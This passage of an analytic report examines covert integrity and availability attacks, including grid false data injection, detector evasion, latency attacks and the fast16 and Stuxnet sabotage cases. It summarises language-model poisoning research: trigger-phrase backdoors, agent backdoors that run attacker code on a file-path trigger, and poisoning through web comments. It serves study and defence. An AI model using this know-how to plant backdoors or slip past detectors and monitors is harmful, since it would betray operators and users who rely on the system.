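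Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge that this plant is unusually resilient. Its designers built it to withstand many faults, it changes slowly, and a simple linear model predicts its behavior well. They caution that many large control systems lack this resilience.

An attacker might also aim to raise running costs rather than breach a safety limit. Huang and colleagues did this by making the reactor purge more raw material, and they expected such an attack to be hard to notice and expensive over time. Under the theory of timing, an attacker has most reason to hide when causing small, repeated losses like these. But they tested the attack without a running-total alarm, so their results don't show how much an attacker could waste while hiding from one.

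### Meters that agree on the wrong answer

The reactor's alarm compares a sensor's readings with a prediction over time. A grid control room can also compare hundreds of meters with one another at a single moment. Its software calculates the state of the network, described by the voltages at its junctions, that best fits all the readings, a process called state estimation. A grid has more meters than unknown quantities, so a faulty meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the rest.

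A small example has one unknown, x, and three meters that should read x, x and 2x. The software picks the value of x that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. It calculates this value by adding the first reading, the second reading and twice the third, then dividing by six. Suppose the true value is 10 and an attacker wants the software to report 13.

| Meters the attacker changes | Readings | Estimate of x | Residuals | Sum of squares |
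|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 13, 10, 20 | 10.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −1 | 7.5 |
| Two | 13, 13, 20 | 11 | 2, 2, −2 | 12 |
| Three | 13, 13, 26 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading barely moves the estimate and leaves an obvious disagreement among the three. Changing two makes the disagreement worse. Changing all three to consistent values removes it, and the software reports 13 with no sign of an error. If the operator protects any one meter, the attacker can't make all three readings agree on a wrong value.

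Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version. Let z be the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state, and H the table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residuals are z − Hx̂. If an attacker wants to move the estimate by c, the attacker adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

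(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings leave the differences between measured and estimated values unchanged, so they pass the test if the true readings would have passed. Liu and colleagues called this false data injection. People now use the term more broadly for feeding a control system readings chosen to mislead it.

The attacker doesn't need to control every meter on a large grid, because each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases the attacker could set a chosen quantity to a chosen false value by changing ten well-chosen meters. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), controlling any m − n + 1 meters guarantees success, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. That comes to all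 three meters in the small example and 823 on the large grid.

Defenders can use the same structure. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that an operator can rule out hidden attacks on a grid with N junctions by protecting N − 1 well-chosen measurements, however many meters the grid has. For 300 junctions, that means protecting 299 measurements, which is a lot of equipment but only about a quarter of the meters on the test grid.

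### A test on control-room software

In 2009 Liu and colleagues warned that undetected errors could "lead to catastrophic impacts". In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) were much more cautious, concluding that the attacks are "strictly limited by real-world constraints" and pose no immediate threat to power grids.

They listed several constraints. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which power companies normally keep inside their control centres and which changes whenever crews take equipment out for maintenance or something breaks. Many of the meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators may notice something odd. The proof also assumes linear equations, whereas real power flows are nonlinear, and the difference matters more on large grids.

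Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested whether the nonlinearity protects a real system from false readings calculated with a simplified linear model. They loaded an invented network of 14 substations into working control-room software. When they changed only the reading they were targeting, for a 260 MW line, the software accepted a shift of 20 MW but rejected the reading once the shift passed about 30 MW. Then they changed seven readings from five substations so that all seven agreed.

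| Shift in the line's reading | Bad-data alarms | Other warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| 50 MW | 0 | 2 |
| 100 MW | 0 | 10 |
| 150 MW | 0 | 27 |
| 200 MW | No estimate | No estimate |

The other warnings came from contingency analysis, a program that checks what would happen if a line or generator failed. With a 50 MW shift, neither program gave the operator a new sign of trouble. With larger shifts, the false data made the grid look fragile. Operators might have investigated, or they might have believed the warnings and rerouted power unnecessarily, which could be what an attacker wanted. At 200 MW, the software couldn't produce an estimate, so the integrity attack had caused an obvious loss of service.

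This is better evidence than a simulation of an idealised estimator, because utilities rely on software of this kind. It supports Liu and colleagues' theory and shows the same trade-off between stealth and damage as the reactor. But the trade-off was far more favourable to the attacker here, because Teixeira and colleagues' false readings could misstate the line's flow by more than half of its nominal value before the software failed.

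They assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network and access to several substations, and they thought such an attacker could probably do more damage in other ways. If they are right, a capable adversary may be able to inject false data but still find other attacks more attractive.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Many researchers have since trained machine-learning models to recognise attacks on grids. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested one on recordings of real grid communications. The detector used only the outer parts of messages, which show who is communicating, how often, and with what type of message. It flagged 98% of the two-minute periods in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11% of those in which an attacker changed the reported values.

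The readiness claim holds for this type of monitor. Defenders who watch only the pattern of traffic are much better prepared for missing data than for false data, because their detector doesn't read the part of the message that contains the values. A better model therefore wouldn't help them detect false data.

Hoque and colleagues then simulated a grid with 14 junctions and gave the detector the residuals from state estimation. It caught 99% of crude false readings. When the false data was consistent across meters, as in the last row of the three-meter example, the detector caught about 6%, even with simulated traffic data added. It also raised false alarms on about 6% of normal readings, so it was no better than guessing at detecting consistent false data.

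The simulations also showed that an attacker with partial knowledge of the grid was the easiest to catch, because false readings that only partly agree leave large residuals. Changing two meters in the small example has the same effect. Against a full nonlinear estimator, false data calculated from a linear model escaped detection only when the attacker knew at least about half of the grid's layout. A partly informed attacker who tries to stay hidden may therefore be easier to detect than one who makes a single crude change.

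Some tests can detect consistent false data. Hoque and colleagues tried two alarms that track the estimated state over time. A forecasting alarm compares each estimate with the recent trend, and a pattern alarm measures how far the estimate lies from the combinations of values that occur in normal operation. Both caught sudden shifts. The table gives the share of trials in which they caught the slowest drift the researchers tested.

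| Size of grid | Forecasting alarm | Pattern alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14 junctions | 10% | 100% |
| 118 junctions | 14% | 48% |

The forecasting alarm fails because its forecasts gradually adapt to the falsified estimates they are based on. The reactor's model avoided this by predicting from the controller's commands. A slow drift also limits what the attacker achieves. By the end of a trial on the smaller grid, the slowest drift had moved its target, a voltage angle, by less than half a degree. A sudden shift could move the angle by four degrees without affecting the ordinary residual test, but the alarms that track the state over time would catch it.

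Published scores for learned detectors may be too high. When Hoque and colleagues shuffled recordings before dividing them into training and test data, their detector scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Shuffling puts nearly identical neighbouring moments in both sets, which makes the test too easy. When they trained the detector on earlier recordings and tested it on later ones, as an operator would have to, the score fell to 0.88. Four other kinds of model also did worse on this test.

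A detector may also fail when the grid changes, and the choice of input can make a large difference. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026), a detector trained on raw meter readings scored only about 0.5 on unfamiliar grid layouts, while one based on residuals scored about 0.99.

That second score differs from the result of Hoque and colleagues, whose detector also had residuals but did no better than guessing. The difference appears to come from how the attacks produced their false data. In the 2026 transfer experiments, neural networks generated false readings that left unusually small residuals. Real meters always have some random error, so readings that fit the grid model too well can look suspicious. Hoque and colleagues' attacker added a consistent shift to real readings and left the random errors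 in place, so the residuals did not reveal the attack.

Attack methods are improving as well. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes earlier methods as giving up either stealth or impact, and reports a better balance in simulation.

### Attackers and operators outside the simulation

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the attack, gave the attacker access to the sensors and usually a good model of the process, and then measured the damage. The results can show which attack does more harm once an attacker has that access and model, but not how often attackers choose it or whether they would think it worth the months of preparation.

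The goal that researchers give the attacker also affects which attack looks better. Cárdenas and colleagues' attacker wanted to cause dangerous pressure, and a false pressure reading suited that goal well. An attacker who only wanted to stop production for a day might find it easier to shut down the control computers, which the reactor simulations didn't include.

Knowledge of the process may be the most important advantage that the simulations give the attacker. Krotofil and colleagues expect an attacker who doesn't know the current state of a plant to cause a nuisance rather than real disruption. Their figures apply to one control scheme, and they would have to repeat the analysis for another scheme on the same plant. An attacker would probably need to make small trial changes on the live system, which defenders could notice. The makers of Stuxnet evidently knew their target in detail,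 but few attackers do.

Physical experiments can check whether real equipment behaves like the models. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, 2012) demonstrated denial of service, replayed readings and false shifts on a laboratory rig of four tanks with wireless controls. However, the researchers still chose the attacks, and the rig had no control-room staff with other duties.

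Real operators could make an attack less or more effective than it is in simulation. In the reactor, they would have had more than half a day to notice the problem and send someone to read a gauge by hand. But they might also have learned to ignore their alarms. Hoque and colleagues' traffic detector would raise about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and they warn that this could wear staff down until they stopped paying attention. It is also uncertain how an operator would have responded to the 27 warnings in Teixeira and colleagues' test, which ran without one.

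## Experiments on machine-learning models

Demand forecasters and attack detectors both learn from past examples, so an attacker who can change the examples can change the model. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind.

Spam filters illustrate the difference between integrity and availability attacks. An attacker who wants to get one fraudulent message through needs the filter to make only one mistake, while an attacker who wants people to give up on the filter needs it to make mistakes all the time. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current US taxonomy, covers both kinds of attack. It describes an early experiment in which researchers padded spam with long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it also blocked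 more ordinary mail.

In NIST's terms, ruining the whole filter is an availability attack, because users can no longer rely on it. Getting one message through is an integrity attack, because the model gives the answer the attacker wants and otherwise works as before.

A filter ruined by poisoned training data keeps running, so calling the poisoning an availability attack departs from the usual meaning of availability. If an attack's class depends on what it does to the system it strikes, then corrupting training data is an integrity attack on the model, and the loss of a usable filter is its consequence. Using "indiscriminate poisoning" for attacks that cause errors broadly and "targeted poisoning" for attacks that cause specific errors avoids the confusion. A backdoor also causes specific errors, but only when the input contains a trigger.

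### What an average hides

Suppose a demand forecaster has an average error of 1.6%, about the same as the neural networks in the Swiss simulation. Indiscriminate poisoning that doubles the error every day raises the average to 3.2%, which anyone who checks the figures will notice. If the attacker instead leaves 364 days alone and makes the forecast miss by 20% on the coldest day of the year, the yearly average rises to 1.65%. That increase of 0.05 percentage points is smaller than the differences between the three Swiss networks before any attack.

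A model's average performance changes by the average change on the affected cases multiplied by their share of all cases. An attacker can therefore badly degrade performance on a few cases without noticeably changing the average. A backdoor may not change the average at all, because the test data will probably not contain the trigger.

NIST therefore expects standard performance measures to reveal most indiscriminate poisoning, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. An operator could catch an attack aimed at the coldest day by testing cold days separately. A backdoor is harder to catch because the operator would have to guess its trigger. NIST also cites a proof that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural patterns in the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, a forecaster may correctly learn that demand is low on public holidays.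 If it also predicts low demand whenever three weather stations report the same temperature, an attacker might have planted that pattern, or it might reflect the local climate.

This is fairly good evidence for the readiness claim, at least where operators judge a model by its average accuracy.

### The access each attack needs

Narrow attacks are stealthier but require more of the attacker in other ways. Mislabelling training examples, the simplest indiscriminate method, takes little skill but may require a large share of the data, according to NIST. Optimised examples can do more harm, but calculating them may require full knowledge of the model and its training data.

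Targeted poisoning needs fewer examples. But most of the methods NIST describes come from experiments on images, and it is unclear how well they would work on meter readings. An attacker can also poison a whole group of cases, such as all cold days, with a number of examples proportional to the size of the group.

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to alter the training data and later put the trigger into the model's input. NIST knows of no other attack that needs both. For a grid forecaster, that could mean corrupting the demand records one year and the weather feed the next. An attacker who already controls the weather feed might gain little from a backdoor, since false temperatures alone did substantial damage in the Swiss simulation. A backdoor makes more sense where it turns a small, inconspicuous change to the input into a large error.

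### Spoiling a whole model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured indiscriminate damage to language models. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text containing different shares of poison, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, the results roughly fit a power law:

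Δ ≈ Cε^a

The constants C and a varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues used higher proportions of poisoned data than backdoor researchers do, because they wanted to see a decline in overall quality.

The exponent a determines how much harm a small dose of poison can do. Halder and colleagues proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with the amount of poison, a should generally be 2. A small dose ε shifts the model in proportion to ε, but because the clean model is at a minimum of the error, the error rises only in proportion to ε². An attacker who used a tenth as much poison would then do a hundredth as much damage.

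The exponents in the trained models were not whole numbers. A proposed explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information, as they do in a simplified statistical model where a number q describes how quickly they thin out. In that model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of quantities to learn, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful. If q is 3, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first setting and more than 20 in the second. Plentiful clean data therefore protects a model's general quality quite well against small doses of poison.

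These experiments may understate the damage an attacker could do. The poison was a fixed string followed by random characters or French text, so a model could learn to produce such text only after the string. An attacker who wanted to degrade all of the model's output would leave the string out.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Clean data gave much less protection against a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on more text, as is normal. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

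The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Perplexity per token rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

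Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had usually stated the attacker's task as a percentage, which made large models look safer because a fixed share of a bigger dataset is more text to plant. The result held when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of the data. It also held when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

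The gibberish attack targets both integrity and availability, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate about what attackers prefer. It covertly corrupts the model, and the trigger then causes a denial of service. A utility that used such a model to summarise fault reports would notice nothing until a report containing the trigger phrase arrived, and then it would get nonsense. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, the attacker would do best to save the backdoor for a day when the stakes were high, because it would be hard to detect before use and obvious afterwards.

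The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the main training run, whereas many other backdoors only become measurable after further training. Their choice is not evidence of what a state service would want.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A backdoor is worth keeping for later use only if it lasts. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. Then, in post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic post-training, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

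Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole process by training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then using only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when a file path contained the word "anthropic". This is far more useful to an attacker than making a model produce gibberish.

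With the largest model, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command on one set of ordinary tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of tries on another. Poisoning did not noticeably change scores on standard tests of ability, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

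If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% result over 32 tries. That rate is high enough for a criminal who wants to get into any one of a thousand computers, but much less useful to an attacker who needs one control room to make one mistake on a particular evening.

The choice of trigger, however, spares the attacker from having to insert it later, because the victim's own request contains the file path. The backdoor also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned data. On a power grid, the name of a substation could serve as a similar trigger. When Hu and colleagues instead used a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant, the attack's success rate after post-training fell to 10.5%.

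The more useful behaviour also took far more poison. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues ran that test only once, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced a lower rate, 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The backdoor survived, but these results give no reason to think that 250 documents would plant any behaviour an attacker wanted.

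Some backdoors do not survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack on the fine-tuning data used to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made models comply more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. When less of the data was poisoned, a later round of training on clean human-preference data disabled the backdoor. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. A likely explanation is that preference training deals directly with harmful requests and has little to do with file paths, but neither experiment tested this.

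### Planting false beliefs through web comments

Someone has to get the poison into the training data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page would end up there. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
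- On those pages, 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the surviving comments passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would mean trying about 190,000 pages, most of which don't take comments. Placing the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used would mean trying about 385 million. Even these figures understate the attacker's task, because the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were many times longer. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments on stored pages to avoid harming real sites, so the comments didn't have to get past moderators.

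They then tested poison without a trigger, which is closer to propaganda. The poison was a set of short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model preferred the favoured company. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Share of poison | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
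|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and using a hundred times as much poison barely changed how much remained. The larger models kept less of the bias than the smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found their backdoor strongest in the largest model. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary training examples can correct a general bias, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they are less likely to correct the behavior it activates. If so, an attacker who wants a lasting effect on a large model has a reason to make that effect depend on a trigger, which also hides it from accuracy tests.

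Graf and colleagues also tested a step that some developers add before training, in which a model rewrites web text. Rewriting removed the gibberish meant to cause denial of service but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The result favours the readiness claim, because a rewriting model discards nonsensical text but cannot detect that a fluent sentence is false.

### Forecasters and detectors on the grid

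A demand forecaster is usually much smaller than a language model and learns from the utility's own records, so web comments won't end up in its training data. Three years of hourly demand come to 26,280 readings, of which 250 would be about 1%. The language-model experiments suggest that a low percentage of poisoned data doesn't by itself make a model safe, but they don't show whether 250 poisoned readings would be enough to plant a backdoor in a forecaster.

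The two sets of grid experiments described at the start fall on opposite sides of the machine-learning distinction between availability and integrity attacks. False temperatures made the Swiss forecasts worse in general. Actual demand becomes known within a day, so the operator would soon see that the forecasts were bad. The attack was covert only in that staff might blame the weather service or the model. Still, an operator who noticed on the second day would already have suffered some of the damage. The backdoored forecasters of solar and other small-scale generation, by contrast, went wrong only when the trigger appeared.

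Attackers can also exploit retraining. Engineers often retrain the detectors that guard industrial plants on recent readings, because a plant's normal behaviour drifts as equipment ages. NIST describes experiments in which an attacker imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and later misses the real attack. The forecasting alarm in Hoque and colleagues' grid simulation had a similar weakness, because it adjusted to falsified readings that drifted slowly.

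NIST classifies the poisoning of the detector as an availability attack. The plant's operators would probably classify it differently, because the detector keeps running, raises no alarm and is wrong about the one thing the attacker cares about.

### Making a model too slow to use

An attacker can also delay a model's answers without changing them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that increase a model's running time or energy use. These are availability attacks in the ordinary sense. Unlike the usual flood of traffic, they can work with a single normal-looking request, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop them.

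Many of these attacks create extra work inside the model. A program that finds objects in a camera image, for example, first proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons. An attacker can alter the scene so that the program proposes thousands of phantom boxes. If the program discards them all, its final answer is unchanged but arrives late.

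Language models are a simpler target because their running time depends on how much text they generate. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one innocent-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

These slowdown attacks weaken the rule that accuracy tests catch attacks on availability. A monitor that checks only whether answers are correct can miss a slowdown, while one that also records running times has a good chance of detecting it. Even then, staff may blame the delay on a busy server. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore doesn't have to falsify anything, so evidence that capable attackers value stealth doesn't by itself show that they prefer integrity attacks.

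How much a delay matters depends on the model's share of the whole system's running time and on the deadline. Making one stage ten times slower makes the whole job take 1.9 times as long if that stage normally takes a tenth of the running time, and 9.1 times as long if it takes nine-tenths. A day-ahead demand forecast that takes 90 minutes instead of ten is a nuisance if staff have all afternoon. The same slowdown would make a model that adjusts a battery's output every few seconds useless, and a trading model that answers even a second late may offer an outdated price.

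Gu and colleagues also point to what the system does when an answer is late. An operator with a decent fallback, such as last week's demand curve, loses only the difference in quality between the fallback and the model's answer, while an operator without one may lose the service. Delays can also build up as requests queue, and can spread to other users of the same computers. A limit on the amount of work helps only if it applies before the stage that takes the most computation. In the camera example, shortening the final list of objects would save almost no work, because the program would already have made all the comparisons.

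Slowing a model down appeals to weak attackers because many of these attacks only require sending the model an input, whereas poisoning requires access to its training data. A capable attacker could use either method, but would probably find a slowdown most attractive where a missed deadline does real harm and the fallback is poor.

### How much the experimenters gave the attacker

High success rates in this field often depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of a common type of classifier, assumes the attacker knows the exact data the model will learn from. The paper describes this as generally unrealistic but justifies it as a worst case, adding that a real attacker could gather similar data instead. Worst-case results help defenders see how bad an attack could get, but they are much less useful for predicting what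 attackers will do.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) similarly complain in *FRAME* that most tools engineers use to evaluate such attacks measure whether an attack works on a model but ignore whether a particular attacker could carry it out on the system where the model runs. In their method, the system's owner answers questions about how easily a specific kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, could change the inputs, and how much harm a wrong answer, a leak or a slowdown would do. The same model can therefore have different weak points in different companies. The few attackers whom investigators have caught don't always use the researchers' methods. Those who got past one commercial phishing detector mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images.

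According to Gu and colleagues, researchers have studied integrity attacks on machine learning much more than availability attacks. A count of published attacks would therefore lean towards integrity, whatever real attackers preferred.

The experimenters chose the attack in advance, as in the plant simulations. Their results show how well poisoning or slowing a model works, but not whether an intruder with the same access would have preferred to delete the records or erase the model.

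## Case histories: covert corruption

Some real intruders, unlike the attackers in the experiments, could choose between corrupting a system and stopping it. There are very few such cases, and investigators usually have to infer the motive from the code.

### A simulation that understated the pressure

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software that made engineering simulation programs return wrong results. Engineers use these programs to predict how a design will behave before building it. The software's makers compiled its main parts in July and August 2005.

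The software installs a driver called fast16 that loads when Windows starts. As the computer reads a program from disk, the driver compares the program's code with 101 patterns and alters the code in memory where it finds a match. Most of the alterations redirect the program's execution. One inserted block only scales the numbers in three of the program's internal lists.

The software copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, so an engineer who distrusted a result and reran the calculation on a second local computer would get the same wrong answer. It did not install itself on computers where it detected any of 18 security products.

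SentinelLABS couldn't identify all the target programs. It named three candidates, used for crash tests, building design and water modelling. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed the crash-test program, LS-DYNA, and added a similar one called AUTODYN. Both can also simulate explosions, and Symantec found that the main tampering routines act only when three conditions hold:

- The user has chosen one of a few mathematical models, most of them for high explosives.
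- A certain quantity in the simulation has reached five times its starting value.
- The density of the simulated material has passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

Uranium normally has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says its density can exceed 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives crush a uranium core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. An engineer simulating a car crash on an infected computer would have got correct results.

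Above that density, the software understated values such as the pressure in the core, and the error grew as the density rose. Symantec gives the density at which each reduction would reach its full size and how much of the true value would remain. If the reduction grows linearly between the starting density and that one, the error at 33 grams per cubic centimetre, a density Symantec used in a test, would be as follows.

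| Program | Density at full reduction (g/cm³) | Share of true value left | Understatement at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 10% |
| AUTODYN, setting 1 | 60 | 42% | 6% |
| AUTODYN, setting 2 | 40 | 10% | 27% |
| AUTODYN, setting 3 | 47 | 10% | 16% |
| AUTODYN, setting 4 | 48 | 8% | 15% |

These errors are not especially subtle. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programmes, thinks engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in a change of 1% to 5%, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Once the density reaches 33 grams per cubic centimetre, every setting in the table exceeds that range. Symantec says an expert might also have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed some values but not related ones.

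The engineers may also have noticed a problem. The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation programs, and the attackers added a group for an older build after one for a newer build. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the engineers may have known that their results were bad but blamed the program or their own design rather than an attack.

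It isn't clear whether the false results made designs look better or worse to the engineers. According to Zero Day, they would have seen too little pressure and concluded that a working design had failed. In Symantec's test, however, the tampering made the simulated material compress more than it should have, which could make a poor design look good. One simulation can show both too little pressure and too much compression, since a material that pushes back less is easier to compress. Symantec leaves open which conclusion the engineers would have drawn and expects delay in either case.

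### Who built fast16, and whether it worked

The evidence of American origin comes from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. One tool contained a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to react so that they would not interfere with another service's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA or an ally made the software and that someone had used it outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show which country did so.

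The evidence that Iran was the target is also circumstantial. Albright points to the timing, the access the makers needed and the focus on uranium, and says that Iranian researchers were using both programs at the time. He can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. A US intelligence assessment concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the compilation date, but Israeli and German intelligence believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright believes that it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations replacing physical tests. That would have made the simulations more important to Iran and a better target.

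Nobody has documented any effect of the attack. Albright expects that it wasted time and damaged morale, but doubts that false results ever reached real hardware. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published before Symantec's, says the attack probably worked, but acknowledges having no solid evidence even of which program it targeted.

The Chinese security company Antiy praised the technical research but attacked its presentation. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* objects to SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. That figure counts back from 2010, when Stuxnet became public, but attackers had already planted Stuxnet in Iran in 2007. Antiy is right about this, and Symantec puts the gap at about two years.

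Antiy also argues that SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, published in April 2026 to intimidate Iran when tension with the United States was high. It cites the timing, the presentation's dramatic language and SentinelOne's links to the US government, none of which establishes a motive. Antiy also treats American responsibility as an established fact, and Symantec's figures contradict its claim that the changes often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. Its warnings about collapsing bridges and dams look much less plausible now that Symantec has identified the trigger.

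The public learned of the software nearly 21 years after it was compiled, though the victims may have found it earlier. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs, in 2016 according to Antiy or 2017 according to Zero Day. Almost none of the programs flagged it. A SentinelOne researcher found the file in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it.

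Software with this much control over Windows could almost certainly have erased the simulation files or stopped the computers from starting. The engineers would then have known they had an intruder and could have restored their files on clean machines. Wrong simulation results could instead have led them to redesign a weapon that didn't need it. If someone used fast16 as designed, the case is strong evidence that an attacker capable of both disruption and corruption chose corruption.

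### Centrifuges that seemed to break by themselves

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Thousands of them spun uranium gas at high speed to separate the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Zero Day reports that the United States tested the software in early 2006 and that a Dutch agent secretly installed it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet closed valves, which raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. While the valves were shut, it showed the operators normal readings it had recorded beforehand. Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuges instead, and the operators again saw normal readings. These versions commanded the centrifuges to speed up from the normal 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for about 15 minutes, and some weeks later slowed them almost to a standstill. The stress on a spinning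 rotor grows with the square of its speed, so any rotor that reached the higher speed would have been under about 76% more stress than usual.

An attacker who controlled the valves and motors could have tried to wreck much of the plant in a day. According to Zero Day, the aim was to do damage gradually, so that engineers could not find the cause and the United States gained time to bring Iran back to negotiations. Sudden destruction would have led Iran to look for sabotage, but centrifuges that kept failing for no apparent reason gave its engineers reason to suspect their own parts and workmanship.

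The later versions were less stealthy. They spread between Windows computers through several previously unknown flaws, which helped them reach new machines but also took them out of Natanz. Antiy dates the discovery to June 2010, when the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda identified the worm, and Zero Day says computers outside the plant had begun to crash. By then, Stuxnet had been in Iran for nearly three years. This is the trade-off Maschmeyer describes, in which an attacker who targets more machines runs a greater risk of discovery.

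Albright's institute calculated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. This estimate is uncertain because Iran's centrifuges often broke on their own, and inspectors could count the machines Iran removed but could not tell which ones Stuxnet had broken. When an attack's damage looks like ordinary wear, it is hard to measure, even for the attacker.

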